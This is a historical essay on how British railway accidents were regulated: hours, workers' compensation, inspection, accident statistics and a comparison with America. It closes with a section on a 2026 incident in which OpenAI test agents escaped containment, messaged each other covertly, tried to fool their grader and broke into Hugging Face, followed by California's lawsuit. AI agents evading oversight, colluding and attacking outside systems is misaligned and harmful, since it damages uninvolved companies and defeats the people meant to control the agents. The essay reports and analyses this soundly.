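The Act set no maximum number of hours. Railway servants, or someone acting for them, could complain to the Board of Trade that their hours were excessive or that they had too little uninterrupted rest or relief from Sunday duty. If the Board found reasonable grounds for the complaint, it could order the company to submit a new schedule of working times. A company that failed to produce a satisfactory schedule or keep to it could be brought before the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal that could fine it up to £100 a day.

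This arrangement avoided much of the divided-responsibility objection, because the company still wrote its own rosters and the Board only decided whether they were reasonable. Others could complain on the men's behalf, so a tired signalman did not have to sign a letter that his superintendent might see. But the Board could act only on complaints, so hours that nobody complained about stayed as they were.

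Over the next few years the Board also appointed two inspectors to investigate accidents to staff. One of its sub-inspectors, Amos Ford, later told a Royal Commission that "some companies think they know best, and do not want any teaching."

### Payment without proof of fault

The Conservatives and their Liberal Unionist allies returned to power in 1895 and passed the Workmen's Compensation Act in 1897. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister behind it, proposed that compensation should no longer depend on whose fault an accident was. The Act applied to railways and a few other dangerous industries. The Fabian Society's *The Workmen's Compensation Act*, a penny guide for workmen, gives the Act's starting date as 1 July 1898.

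According to Moore's *The Act that gave Compensation to Workers*, a man who was off work for more than two weeks received half his average earnings under the Act. If he came back to lighter, worse-paid work, the employer had to make up some of the difference. A dead man's dependants received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. Even the minimum was 50% more than the most the North Western's fund had paid for a death in 1893. Employers could still contract out, but only if the Registrar of Friendly Societies certified that their scheme was at least as good for the men as the Act.

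An employer could refuse to pay if the accident was due to the worker's serious and wilful misconduct, and companies tested how far this exception went. In 1903 a relief signalman named Love was travelling to his signal box on a passenger train. When it slowed for the crew to exchange tokens, which authorised trains to use a single line, he tried to step off, slipped under the train and lost his left arm. The company refused to pay because he had broken its regulations. The union took the case to court and won him payment for nine of his eleven weeks off work. Under the old law his own carelessness would almost certainly have defeated his claim.

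Few men could have fought such a case alone, so claims became a large part of the union's work. It advised members how to apply, checked the sums and negotiated with companies. A county court judge settled whatever the two sides could not agree. Workers could still sue for negligence, but *Beveridge, Workmen's Compensation and the Alternative Remedy* (2009) finds that this right declined in importance until the 1930s.

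Accidents to workers now cost the companies substantial sums. In 1898 the Great Western paid just under £8,600 in compensation to passengers and employees together. In 1913, according to Esbester, it paid just under £32,000 to employees alone, and a little over £5,100 to passengers.

One historian who re-examined the debates of the 1890s concludes that making employers pay compensation did not make workers safer. On this account, safety did not improve in the ten years after the Act took effect in 1898 and may have got worse, while employers escaped the unlimited liability of Asquith's Bill at little cost. The account also implies that the Liberals were right to argue that prevention mattered more than payment and that Chamberlain's scheme would do nothing for it. The workmen's representatives had been saying much the same. Hansard records a speaker in the Commons debate of 3 May 1897 acknowledging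 their view that payment for a lost life or limb was not what they chiefly wanted.

The railway figures are mixed. Accidents killed 582 railway workers and injured 15,584 in 1899, the Act's first full calendar year. Esbester's *Reinvention, Renewal, or Repetition?* gives yearly averages of 485 killed and 20,737 injured from 1900 to 1913, with the numbers rising over the period. The total killed or injured was close to 30,000 by 1913, according to *I heard the sound of the train* in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine.

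Deaths are the more reliable measure because they were harder to leave out of the returns. They were lower on average than in 1899, though that was only one year. The rise in injuries is harder to interpret. The Board widened its definition of an accident in 1906, so companies had to report injuries they had previously left out. Compensation probably added to the count, because a man who wanted his half-pay now had a reason to report a crushed finger. Traffic was also growing and work was speeding up. The figures are consistent with the historian's finding, but they cannot prove it for the railways or show what would have happened without the Act.

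The effect was probably weak because the payments were small. If all 485 deaths in an average year had cost the maximum of £300, the United Kingdom's railways would have paid £145,500 in total. To save part of that sum by fitting safer couplings, the companies would have had to convert all the country's wagons, including the large fleets owned by collieries. The Act therefore gave companies a financial reason to adopt cheap safety measures but not expensive ones.

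### The Act of 1900 and its rules

A Royal Commission on accidents to railway servants took evidence in 1899. In July of that year, the companies' association recorded that "no case for immediate legislation has been made out" and that the companies should have time to act voluntarily. Colonel Sir Francis Marindin, of the Board's Railway Department, warned the Commission that wider powers for the Board would take responsibility away from the companies, where he thought it belonged.

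This was Captain Galton's old objection, and it carried little weight in the case of shunters, because their accidents had long cost the companies little or nothing. The Act of 1897 weakened it further by making companies pay regardless of fault. A company that fitted a brake on the Board's orders could not use those orders as a defence if the brake failed and hurt somebody.

The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900* let the Board of Trade make rules on twelve subjects, including the lighting of goods yards, power brakes on engines, and the protection of men repairing the track. Another was brake levers on both sides of wagons, so that a shunter could reach the brake from either side. The list did not include automatic couplings. The Board could also make rules about any other avoidable danger, after giving the company a chance to deal with it. It could order companies to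 adopt a safer appliance or stop using a dangerous one.

The companies had several ways to resist. The Board had to publish each rule in draft and allow at least a month for objections. Anyone affected who was still dissatisfied after the Board's reply could take the objection to the Railway and Canal Commission, and if the Commission found it reasonable, the Board could not make the rule. Both bodies had to consider whether a rule would materially interfere with trade or with the necessary operations of a railway.

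Richard Bell, the union's general secretary, entered Parliament for Derby in 1900. In February 1901 he asked what the Board had done, and the President replied that it was preparing rules and that the leading companies were already taking steps of their own (Hansard, 1901). Rules on nine of the twelve subjects came into force on 8 August 1902. By March 1903, according to Hansard (1903), the Board's officers had inspected 46 stations and yards after complaints about poor lighting, and the companies had made or were making every improvement the officers thought essential.

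By contrast, the rule on brake levers, which affected hundreds of thousands of wagons, came before the Railway and Canal Commission in 1902, and the Board had to redraw it. Arguments over the design continued, and the rule did not take effect until 1911. Even then, a company with more than 20,000 vehicles had up to twenty years to comply. Companies went on winning extensions until the government suspended the rules at the outbreak of war in 1939.

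The historian Ewan Knox, whose work Esbester uses, calls the companies' method "regulatory bargaining". They promised to cooperate and in exchange avoided harsher laws. The 1900 Act was a much-revised version of a bill the companies had strongly disliked. In 1906 the Board set up a committee to test safety appliances, with one member each from the Railway Department, the unions and the companies. By December 1907, after six meetings, the committee had decided that fitting automatic couplers to existing wagons was impracticable and that extensive tests would have no value.

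Esbester suspects that the companies steered the committee to this conclusion, but admits that this is difficult to prove. The collieries also opposed the change, and a wagon with a new coupler would have been of limited use until other wagons had one too. In 1912 the union's newspaper complained that agitation over safety had weakened once the committee existed. Knox calculated that from 1908 to 1913 an average of 30 shunters died and 926, about one in fifteen, were injured each year.

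### "Safety First"

In 1913 the Great Western tried a new approach borrowed from America. Ralph Richards had started a "Safety First" campaign on the Chicago and North Western Railway in 1910, and by 1913 it had spread to about 70 per cent of American railway mileage. A Great Western memorandum of March 1913 proposed copying the campaign, and the company wrote to American railroads for their material.

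Until then the company had taught safety through circulars, supervisors and a rule book written like a statute. One rule required men on the track to stop work in fog or snow if their foreman thought they would not have enough warning of a train, provided that stopping did not endanger the trains. The new campaign used plain language and photographs in the staff magazine. Often one photograph showed how a man had been working when his accident happened, and another showed the correct way. Booklets and competitions followed.

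Esbester calls the campaign a renewal of older ideas because it still made workers responsible for avoiding accidents. It did not require new machinery or different working methods, so it left the dangers of the system in place. *The Birth of Modern Safety* (Esbester, 2026) describes a wider shift from formal, punitive measures to persuasion, and its chapter on the workers' responses is titled "All bunkum".

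He reads the campaign as a way to forestall legislation. The companies had been under pressure for more than ten years, the unions wanted stronger rules, and "Safety First" let the companies show that they were already dealing with the problem. In May 1914 the government appointed a committee to consider whether railway workers needed further legal protection. The next month a trade paper, the *Railway Engineer*, declared that the government had no good reason to interfere. The Board's chief inspecting officer, Lieutenant-Colonel von Donop, told the committee that the companies were making "tremendous efforts to make the men more careful".

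This explains the timing well, but the compensation bill could also have been a motive. The Great Western was paying about £32,000 a year to its injured workers, so a magazine article that prevented even a few accidents would soon have covered its cost. If compulsory payment did make the company more careful, we would expect inexpensive campaigns like this one. A manager could easily have had both motives.

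The inspectors were receptive because they largely shared the companies' view of why workers got hurt. Between 1900 and 1939 the companies blamed more than 95 per cent of casualties in their returns on the men's own carelessness, and state inspectors blamed it for about 90 per cent of those they investigated. Esbester thinks that senior officials and railway managers saw safety in much the same way, though he does not go as far as saying that the companies had captured the Railway Department. Von Donop's predecessor, Sir Arthur Yorke, retired from the inspectorate in 1913 and joined the Great Western's board the following year.

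Jimmy Thomas, the railwaymen's assistant secretary, complained to the 1914 committee about how long the Board took to make its rules. War broke out that August, and the committee never reported.

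## Which measures made the railways safer

By 1914 a railway company that hurt people could face a passenger's lawsuit, a compensation claim from a worker, an inspector's published report and an order from the Board of Trade. These pressures built up over the same decades in which train travel became far safer, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The accident figures are also hard to compare over time, because the rules on what companies had to count kept changing.

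### What the figures counted

William Farr, the statistician who set up the national system for recording causes of death, counted 797 people killed on the railways in 1868. The Board of Trade's return showed about 150. According to an article from the Royal Statistical Society (2013), the figures differ because Farr used death certificates, whereas the Board used the companies' reports. The law did not require every company to report, and Farr thought that probably none reported people who died some weeks after an injury.

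The Board's totals are also inconsistent. The Board of Trade report for 1856 lists 281 deaths: 27 passengers, 142 workers and 112 other people, of whom 67 were trespassers. If the 1856 and 1868 totals were both right, railway deaths almost halved in twelve years. The Act of 1871 then made companies report every death, and the returns for 1874 listed 788 deaths among workers alone. Fuller reporting is a far more likely explanation for the rise than the lines becoming five times as deadly.

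The definition of a reportable accident widened again in 1895 and 1906, and Esbester notes that companies reported accidents in their factories to the Home Office instead of the Board. Injury totals are therefore nearly useless for comparisons over long periods. Figures for worker deaths are usable from the 1870s. The most reliable figure is the number of passengers who died from causes beyond their control, because a company could hardly hide a crash.

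### The passenger's risk

Only eight of the 27 passengers killed in 1856 died from causes beyond their control, seven of them in train accidents. The Board did not yet have that year's traffic figures, so it could not calculate a rate. For other years, the usual measure is journeys per passenger killed.

The Board's count of journeys left out those made by season-ticket holders, so Adams added 19 per cent to allow for them. *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reports later figures, published by J. Holt Schooling in *The Railway Magazine* in 1903, that seem to leave out season-ticket journeys. Removing Adams's allowance makes his rates roughly comparable with the later ones.

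| Period | Journeys per passenger killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1847–49 | about 4.7 million | Adams: five times the risk of 1878, which was 1 in 23.5 million |
| 1859–69 | 10.7 million | Adams |
| 1866–68 | about 7.2 million | Farr: 35 deaths a year, 250.6 million journeys in 1867 |
| 1870–77 | about 12.2 million | Adams: 14.5 million divided by 1.19 |
| 1877–81 | 17.9 million | Schooling |
| 1897–1901 | 75.6 million | Schooling |

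Farr's rate is worse than Adams's for the surrounding years. Farr may have included some passengers who died through their own carelessness, and his three years include the Abergele accident, which killed 33 people.

Over half a century the risk per journey fell about sixteenfold. Counting errors could not plausibly explain a fall that large, so we can be confident that passengers became much safer. But comparisons over a few years are unreliable. Adams gives one death in 11 million journeys for the four years before 1874, one in 5.5 million for 1874 and one in 50 million for 1877. In 1908 no passenger died in a train accident.

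Farr warned that a rate per journey made trains seem safer than they were. Passengers liked to say that a first-class railway carriage was the safest place a person could be. With season-ticket holders included, Farr put the chance of death at 0.00000012 a journey, but the average journey lasted only about half an hour. There are 17,520 half-hours in a year, so a person who travelled without stopping would run a yearly risk of about 2 in 1,000, compared with an ordinary death rate of 10 in 1,000 for a man of thirty.

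### The worker's risk

The natural measure of safety for workers is annual deaths per thousand employed. Turnip Rails Waiting Room's *Which Railway Employees Suffered the most Accidents in 1888?* (2012) gives the Board's figures of 346 killed among 346,426 workers. Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives British rates for three later years.

| Year | Workers killed | Deaths per 1,000 | Basis |
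|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | 142 | about 1.4 | "nearly 100,000" workers; companies left out some deaths |
| 1874 | 788 | at least 2.3 | divided by the workforce of 1888 |
| 1888 | 346 | 1.0 | 346,426 workers |
| 1889 | not given | 1.14 | Aldrich |
| 1895 | not given | 0.95 | Aldrich |
| 1901 | not given | 0.89 | Aldrich |

The rate for 1874 is a minimum, because the companies presumably employed fewer people then than in 1888. The Board's figures for the London and North Western also imply a fall, from 2.3 deaths per thousand in 1878 to just under 1 in 1888.

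A worker's risk of death at least halved between the mid-1870s and 1888, then fell much more slowly. The year 1874 was bad for passengers and may have been unusually bad for workers too. Still, most of the improvement came before the Acts of 1889, 1893, 1897 and 1900.

### Did damages make companies careful?

Farr believed that the risk to passengers had fallen fivefold since the 1840s because companies feared having to compensate the families of the rich. Like *All the Year Round*, he thought that poorer passengers on the same trains benefited too.

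Accident compensation was large enough to matter. According to Adams, British companies paid more than $11 million between 1867 and 1871, or some £440,000 a year at about five dollars to the pound.

Farr's claim that the risk fell fivefold is less certain. If the risk was one in 8.3 million journeys in his day, a fivefold fall means it was about one in 1.7 million in the 1840s. Adams's figures put it at one in 4.7 million by the end of that decade, and by Adams's reckoning the fivefold fall took until 1878. Companies were also improving their signals and track during these years. In its report for 1856, the Board found that badly defective track had caused none of that year's accidents, and credited better ways of joining the rails.

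William Galt, a member of the Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, took the opposite view from Farr in a separate report of 1877, which Adams summarises. Galt argued that safety equipment cost the companies more than it would save them in damages. The companies were in effect insuring their passengers, with the money they saved on equipment as the premium.

Both arguments could be right for different companies. Automatic brakes would have cost one large company more than the New Cross collision cost the Brighton line, but less than two such collisions. A busy passenger line that expected two over the life of its brakes had a good reason to buy them, while a quiet line that might never have one did not. The threat of damages was probably weakest on the lines that were slowest to modernise.

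Farr also designed an insurance scheme that the railway companies would run. They would keep the premiums if nobody died and lose money if many people did. He valued a life by the earnings the family had lost, less what the dead man would have spent on himself. By this method, a 25-year-old Norfolk farm labourer's life was worth £246, and a professional man's was worth thousands of pounds. To save families from risky lawsuits, he proposed standard payments of £1,361 for a first-class passenger, £1,000 for second class and £600 for third.

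He priced £1,000 of cover at 1s 5d a year. A regular traveller made about 600 journeys a year, each with a risk of 0.00000012, which gives a yearly risk of 0.000072. Multiplying that by £1,000 gives £0.072, or about 1s 5d.

Nobody adopted Farr's scheme of standard payments, and it might have weakened the financial pressure that he credited with making railways safer. Even if all 35 passengers killed in an average year had been travelling first class, the companies would have paid less than £48,000 between them, about a ninth of what they were paying in damages, although damages also covered injuries. Farr had observed that a carriage full of curates might cost a company less than two bishops. Standard payments would have removed the risk of unusually large damages for passengers such as bishops.

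Damages probably made companies more careful, but there is no good evidence of how much. Nobody seems to have compared companies that faced heavy claims with those that did not.

### What the inspectors achieved

ORR, the inspectorate's successor, says that Britain's good railway safety record has "mostly come about through the work of the Railway Inspectorate". ORR is not an impartial judge of this, but some evidence supports its claim.

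The Midland Railway, for example, formally protested in June 1866 at having to install interlocking before the Board would let new lines open. The company said it was acting "in direct opposition to their own convictions", according to a report by Captain Tyler that Adams quotes. By 1870 Tyler could point to the new Cannon Street station in London, which handled 652 trains and more than 35,000 passengers on a winter day. The South Eastern Railway, which ran the station, had no train accident that year. Tyler thought the signalmen could not have worked for an hour without an accident if they had not had interlocking.

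Here the inspectors were right to disagree with a large company, but they could do more than advise, because the Board could delay a new line.

Published inquiries probably helped most by showing what was going wrong, so that juries, shareholders and Parliament could act. Something similar happened in the United States, where the new federal Interstate Commerce Commission published its first railway accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. According to Aldrich, they showed how dangerous train crews' work was, and in 1893 Congress made safer couplings and brakes compulsory. We can be fairly confident that inquiries made the other measures work better, but much less confident that publicity alone would have been enough.

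### Did deaths fall faster after 1889?

The fall in risk per journey appears to have sped up after 1879. Between 1848 and 1879, the midpoints of the first and fifth periods in the passenger table, the risk fell by a factor of about 3.8, halving every sixteen years. Over the next twenty years, during which an Act made block working, interlocking and automatic brakes compulsory, it fell by a factor of 4.2, halving about every ten years.

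However, the Tay Bridge fell in December 1879. Schooling's rate implies about 162 passenger deaths between 1877 and 1881, and the collapse caused 60 to 75 of them. No signal or brake could have saved those passengers. Without their deaths, the risk in those five years was about one death in 30 million journeys, which makes the earlier halving time about twelve years and the later one about fifteen. Excluding the bridge therefore makes progress appear to slow down rather than speed up.

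Farnworth also dates a total of 520 passenger deaths to 1887–1901. That would make the ten years from 1887 by far the deadliest in Schooling's figures, so the total more likely covers the whole period from 1877. If so, 285 passengers died between 1882 and 1896, at least 78 of them at Armagh if all the dead there were passengers. Excluding Armagh, about 14 passengers died each year, compared with about 15 a year from 1897 to 1901, when there were far more journeys. These figures show no sudden change around 1889.

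The Act could have made railways safer without causing a clear break in the national average, because it mainly affected the companies that had been slower to adopt safety measures. The best evidence for the Act is still Hutchinson's finding about the brakes at Armagh.

A comparison with France modestly supports tighter regulation. For 1859 to 1869, Adams found one passenger death per 13 million journeys in France, against one per 10.7 million in Britain. French trains ran under stricter rules, but they were also slower and less crowded.

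### Passengers and workers compared

If lawsuits or inspection were the main reason the railways became safer, workers' safety should have improved much less than passengers', because workers had weaker legal claims and, for most of the century, inspectors did not investigate their ordinary accidents. Whether it did varies by cause of death.

In the Board of Trade report for 1856, train accidents killed 25 of the 142 workers who died, or 18 per cent. In 1908 they killed 6 of 432, or 1.4 per cent. A worker's risk of dying in a train accident was about one in 4,000 in 1856. By 1908 it was at most about one in 58,000, a figure based on the smaller workforce of 1888. The risk had therefore fallen at least fourteenfold, close to the improvement for passengers.

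Drivers, firemen and guards could seldom sue for a colleague's mistake before 1880, so their own claims cannot explain most of this fall. Block signals, interlocking and better brakes protected them because they rode in the same trains as the passengers. The fall is strong evidence that the equipment worked, but it doesn't show why the companies bought it, because passengers' lawsuits, inspectors' reports and the Act of 1889 all put pressure on them to do so.

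The other 426 workers who died in 1908 were mostly shunting, working on the track or walking along it. Block signals could not protect workers who stepped in front of a train. The types of accident had changed little since 1856, when 45 workers died while crossing or standing on the line, 26 falling from or trying to board moving trains, 24 shunting or coupling, and 12 working on the track.

Weak legal rights may partly explain why these men went on dying, but the men also lacked close inspection and compulsory equipment, so we cannot tell from the contrast which they needed most. Their work was also harder to make safe. A company could keep two trains apart with a signal, but keeping men away from moving wagons meant changing how a whole goods yard worked.

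According to Aldrich, the death rate did fall in one dangerous group, the guards, brakesmen and shunters, from 4.26 per thousand in 1889 to 2.21 in 1901. The first safety rules under the Act of 1900 came into force in August 1902, so they cannot have caused this fall. The Acts on working hours and compensation might have contributed, as might the new inspectors of staff accidents.

### The United States

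American railways faced lawsuits but very little official investigation, and Adams complained that there was no reliable national record of accidents. Damages could be heavy. A collision at Revere, Massachusetts, in 1871 cost the company more than half a million dollars, and a bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876 cost more than $600,000.

Even so, American railways were much more dangerous. Schooling found that the risk to passengers was almost eight times higher than in Britain, though he noted that American journeys were longer and that the American figures might include passengers who had caused their own accidents. Nearly 12,000 people died on American railways in 1907, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's summary of Aldrich's book *Death Rode the Rails*. *A Board of Trade return*, a 1907 notice, gives 1,169 deaths in the working of British trains in 1906. Dividing these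 totals by each country's train mileage in 1900 gives about 14 deaths per million train-miles in America and 3 in Britain.

The inspectors may not fully explain the difference, because the two systems also differed in other ways. Each mile of British railway carried an average of fifty trains a day, compared with twelve on each mile of American line. Aldrich explains that thin traffic and high wages led American companies to build cheaply and install few signals. They also carried more freight, which was more dangerous for crews than passenger traffic.

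Massachusetts, a small and densely settled state, is a better match for Britain. It also had railroad commissioners, including Adams, who investigated the Revere collision. He found one passenger death in about 13 million journeys there, almost the same as in Britain in the 1870s. The big difference was in deaths of people outside the trains. Britain's railways did seventeen times as much work as those of Massachusetts but killed fewer than eight times as many people. Adams put this down to level crossings and the American habit of walking on the tracks. British law discouraged both, and had required gates at crossings since 1842. These simple rules, binding on companies from early on, probably saved many lives.

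The strongest evidence for compulsory equipment also comes from America. A law of 1893 required American companies to fit automatic couplings, a requirement British companies avoided. Aldrich's figures cover the years before and after the law.

| Deaths per 1,000 a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British guards, brakesmen and shunters: all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American train crews: all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
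| British guards, brakesmen and shunters: coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| American train crews: coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |

American coupling deaths fell by 55 per cent and British ones by 21 per cent. American crews' risk from coupling fell from almost twice the British level to nearly the same level, although their work overall was still more than three times as deadly. Couplings prevented deaths from a kind of accident that British companies had long blamed on the men.

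The law deserves only part of the credit, because the new couplings and brakes also made railways more productive, and companies had begun fitting them after 1888. The equipment did not make the whole job safer. Deaths from coupling, and from falls and low bridges while braking, fell by 2.17 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, but the overall death rate fell by only 1.17, so the rate from other causes must have risen.

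American experience also suggests that liability improves safety if it costs companies enough. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers killed in American industry received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's pay. A federal law of 1908 raised the cost to a railway company of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. According to Aldrich, large companies suddenly became interested in safety, and death rates among railway workers fell steadily after 1910.

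The British Act of 1897, with its maximum payment of £300 (about $1,500), had no such clear effect. One likely reason is that British railways already had a much lower death rate, so fewer cheap improvements remained. The American safety campaigns also began at about the same time as the new American law, so the law's own effect is hard to isolate.

Federal inspectors began checking American locomotives in service in 1912. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, finds that the inspectors sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, partly by dealing with managers who had not acted in their companies' interest. But the gains came at a high cost and stalled after 1932.

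### Boilers and private inspectors

Thousands of British factories had steam boilers that could explode, and until 1882 the government hardly regulated them. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Peter Bartrip describes how private inspection developed instead. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to head off government inspection. From 1859 insurance companies offered inspection along with cover.

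Privately inspected boilers had a good safety record, but in 1870 there were fewer than 20,000 of them, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The owners who paid for inspection were probably the careful ones anyway. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners went on using boilers that their insurers had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results. Many owners took out a policy of perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake did not always inspect.

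Recorded deaths from boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, faster than steam power grew. Better recording explains some of the increase. But between 1863 and 1868 boilers killed 390 people, while the railways killed 244 passengers. Boiler victims could seldom sue successfully, and only a coroner's jury examined the cause. One engineer told MPs in 1871 that he knew of no claim against a boiler's owner under the Fatal Accidents Act. In the same years, railway companies had to answer to both juries and inspectors, and the risk to their passengers was falling.

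Boiler deaths also began to fall from about 1870, although industry was using many more boilers. The fall began more than ten years before Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which provided only for inquiries after an explosion. Deaths averaged 71 a year in the 1860s, 51 a year from 1878 to 1881 and 31 a year from 1882 to 1885. Between the last two periods, explosions fell only from about 43 a year to 39. Sixteen people had died in a single explosion at Batley shortly before the Act, so a few bad accidents could account for much of the fall in deaths between those periods.

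Bartrip suggests several reasons for the long decline. Boiler makers switched from wrought iron to stronger mild steel after 1865, and improved their riveting and the design of boiler ends. Better medical care may have saved some of the injured. Private inspection, better-trained staff and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 may also have helped. He does not claim to know how much each contributed.

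Boilers were dangerous but became safer with little compulsion, which is a reason not to give the state too much credit. Private insurance seems to have been effective for the owners who bought it, but too many went without it for it to have protected the public. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate because nobody measured how careful the insured owners would have been without their insurers.

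### Steel, traffic and profit

Better materials must also have made railways safer, but they cannot explain most of the fall, because most train accidents were collisions. According to Adams, 54 per cent of the 755 accidents that British inspectors investigated between 1874 and 1878 were collisions. Track defects caused 13 per cent, and defects in engines and vehicles caused 10 per cent. Schooling found that collisions still made up 60 per cent of train accidents in the 1890s.

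Stronger rails and wheels could have prevented only about a quarter of the accidents in the 1870s, although some of those, like the derailment at Shipton-on-Cherwell, were very deadly. Better carriages probably did more to reduce injuries. In 1877 a Board of Trade official pointed out that crashes threw second- and third-class passengers against bare wood, while padding protected people in first class.

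Denser traffic put more trains at risk of colliding, but it also spread the cost of a signal box over more trains and fares. An American company running twelve trains a day on a line had much less reason to pay for a signal box than a British company running fifty. Some of Britain's advantage may therefore have come from its crowded railways rather than its laws.

Some safety equipment also paid for itself. In 1857 Captain Galton recommended the telegraph partly because it would let companies put off building extra tracks. The London and North Western was then considering a third line between Bletchley and London. Galton quoted an American superintendent who said that the telegraph let him run more trains on a single track than he could on a double track without it. Companies would therefore probably have installed much of their signalling for profit eventually, even without the inspectors.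 But the Midland's protest of 1866 shows that companies did not always recognise their own interests, so the inspectors probably brought the change forward by some years.

The profit motive did much less to protect shunters, because no company gained much from fitting new couplings on its own. The American law of 1893 required every company to fit them.

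## Who answers for harm from frontier AI in 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack and had tried to seal the test off from the internet. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was roughly in the position of a farmer whose hay caught fire as a train passed.

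### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. During training in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that stored software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of these messages in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same server on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. Their staff fixed the faults they had found and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

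By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again and had found another route to the internet. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different version, in which OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. How badly OpenAI's monitoring failed depends on which account is correct, but in both, the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

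The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI has admitted to several decisions that made the attack possible. It ran the agents without the safeguards in its public products. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It now believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also set tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

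### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also gave access to three researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the researchers' report is 91 (Fortune, 2026).

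*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked. Their instructions had told them to use only one specified weakness in their target, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

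OpenAI could therefore say that its agents had broken the rules, as railway companies said of their signalmen. The researchers could not test how far that excuse was justified, because OpenAI had limited their inquiry. They agreed on seven questions with the company on 29 July and spent six days on its premises. The questions covered which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to work together in some cases, which might explain why these agents cooperated so readily, but that was also outside the agreed scope.

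OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This period left out the first messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. They could ask for data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

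They did get about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. This was far too much to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. The same model ran the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the incident. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

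Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is much less useful for deciding who at OpenAI should have acted differently. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to examine how the motives behind the behaviour arose from training and deployment. OpenAI did not agree to such an investigation.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two laws much older than the AI industry. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

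Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to his complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

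Bonta's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, on 30 September. He says the company responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. He refused to blame the machines at a press conference and said that the people who build and run them must take responsibility (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

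OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. A statement quoted by Smalley (2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) described the METR and Redwood report as commissioned by OpenAI, although the researchers took no payment.

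This reply is not a denial that the agents escaped. If other companies had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, which would help it against the charge of unfairness. It would help less against the charge of deception, which depends on whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it did. OpenAI has already admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests, so the deception charge will depend largely on the exact wording of its earlier promises.

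The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California's courts have applied public-nuisance law to industrial products, as in 2017, when an appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint in homes. But that paint was already on the walls of thousands of houses, while Bonta's claim partly concerns attacks that have not happened yet. A court may doubt that the risk of such attacks already interferes with a public right.

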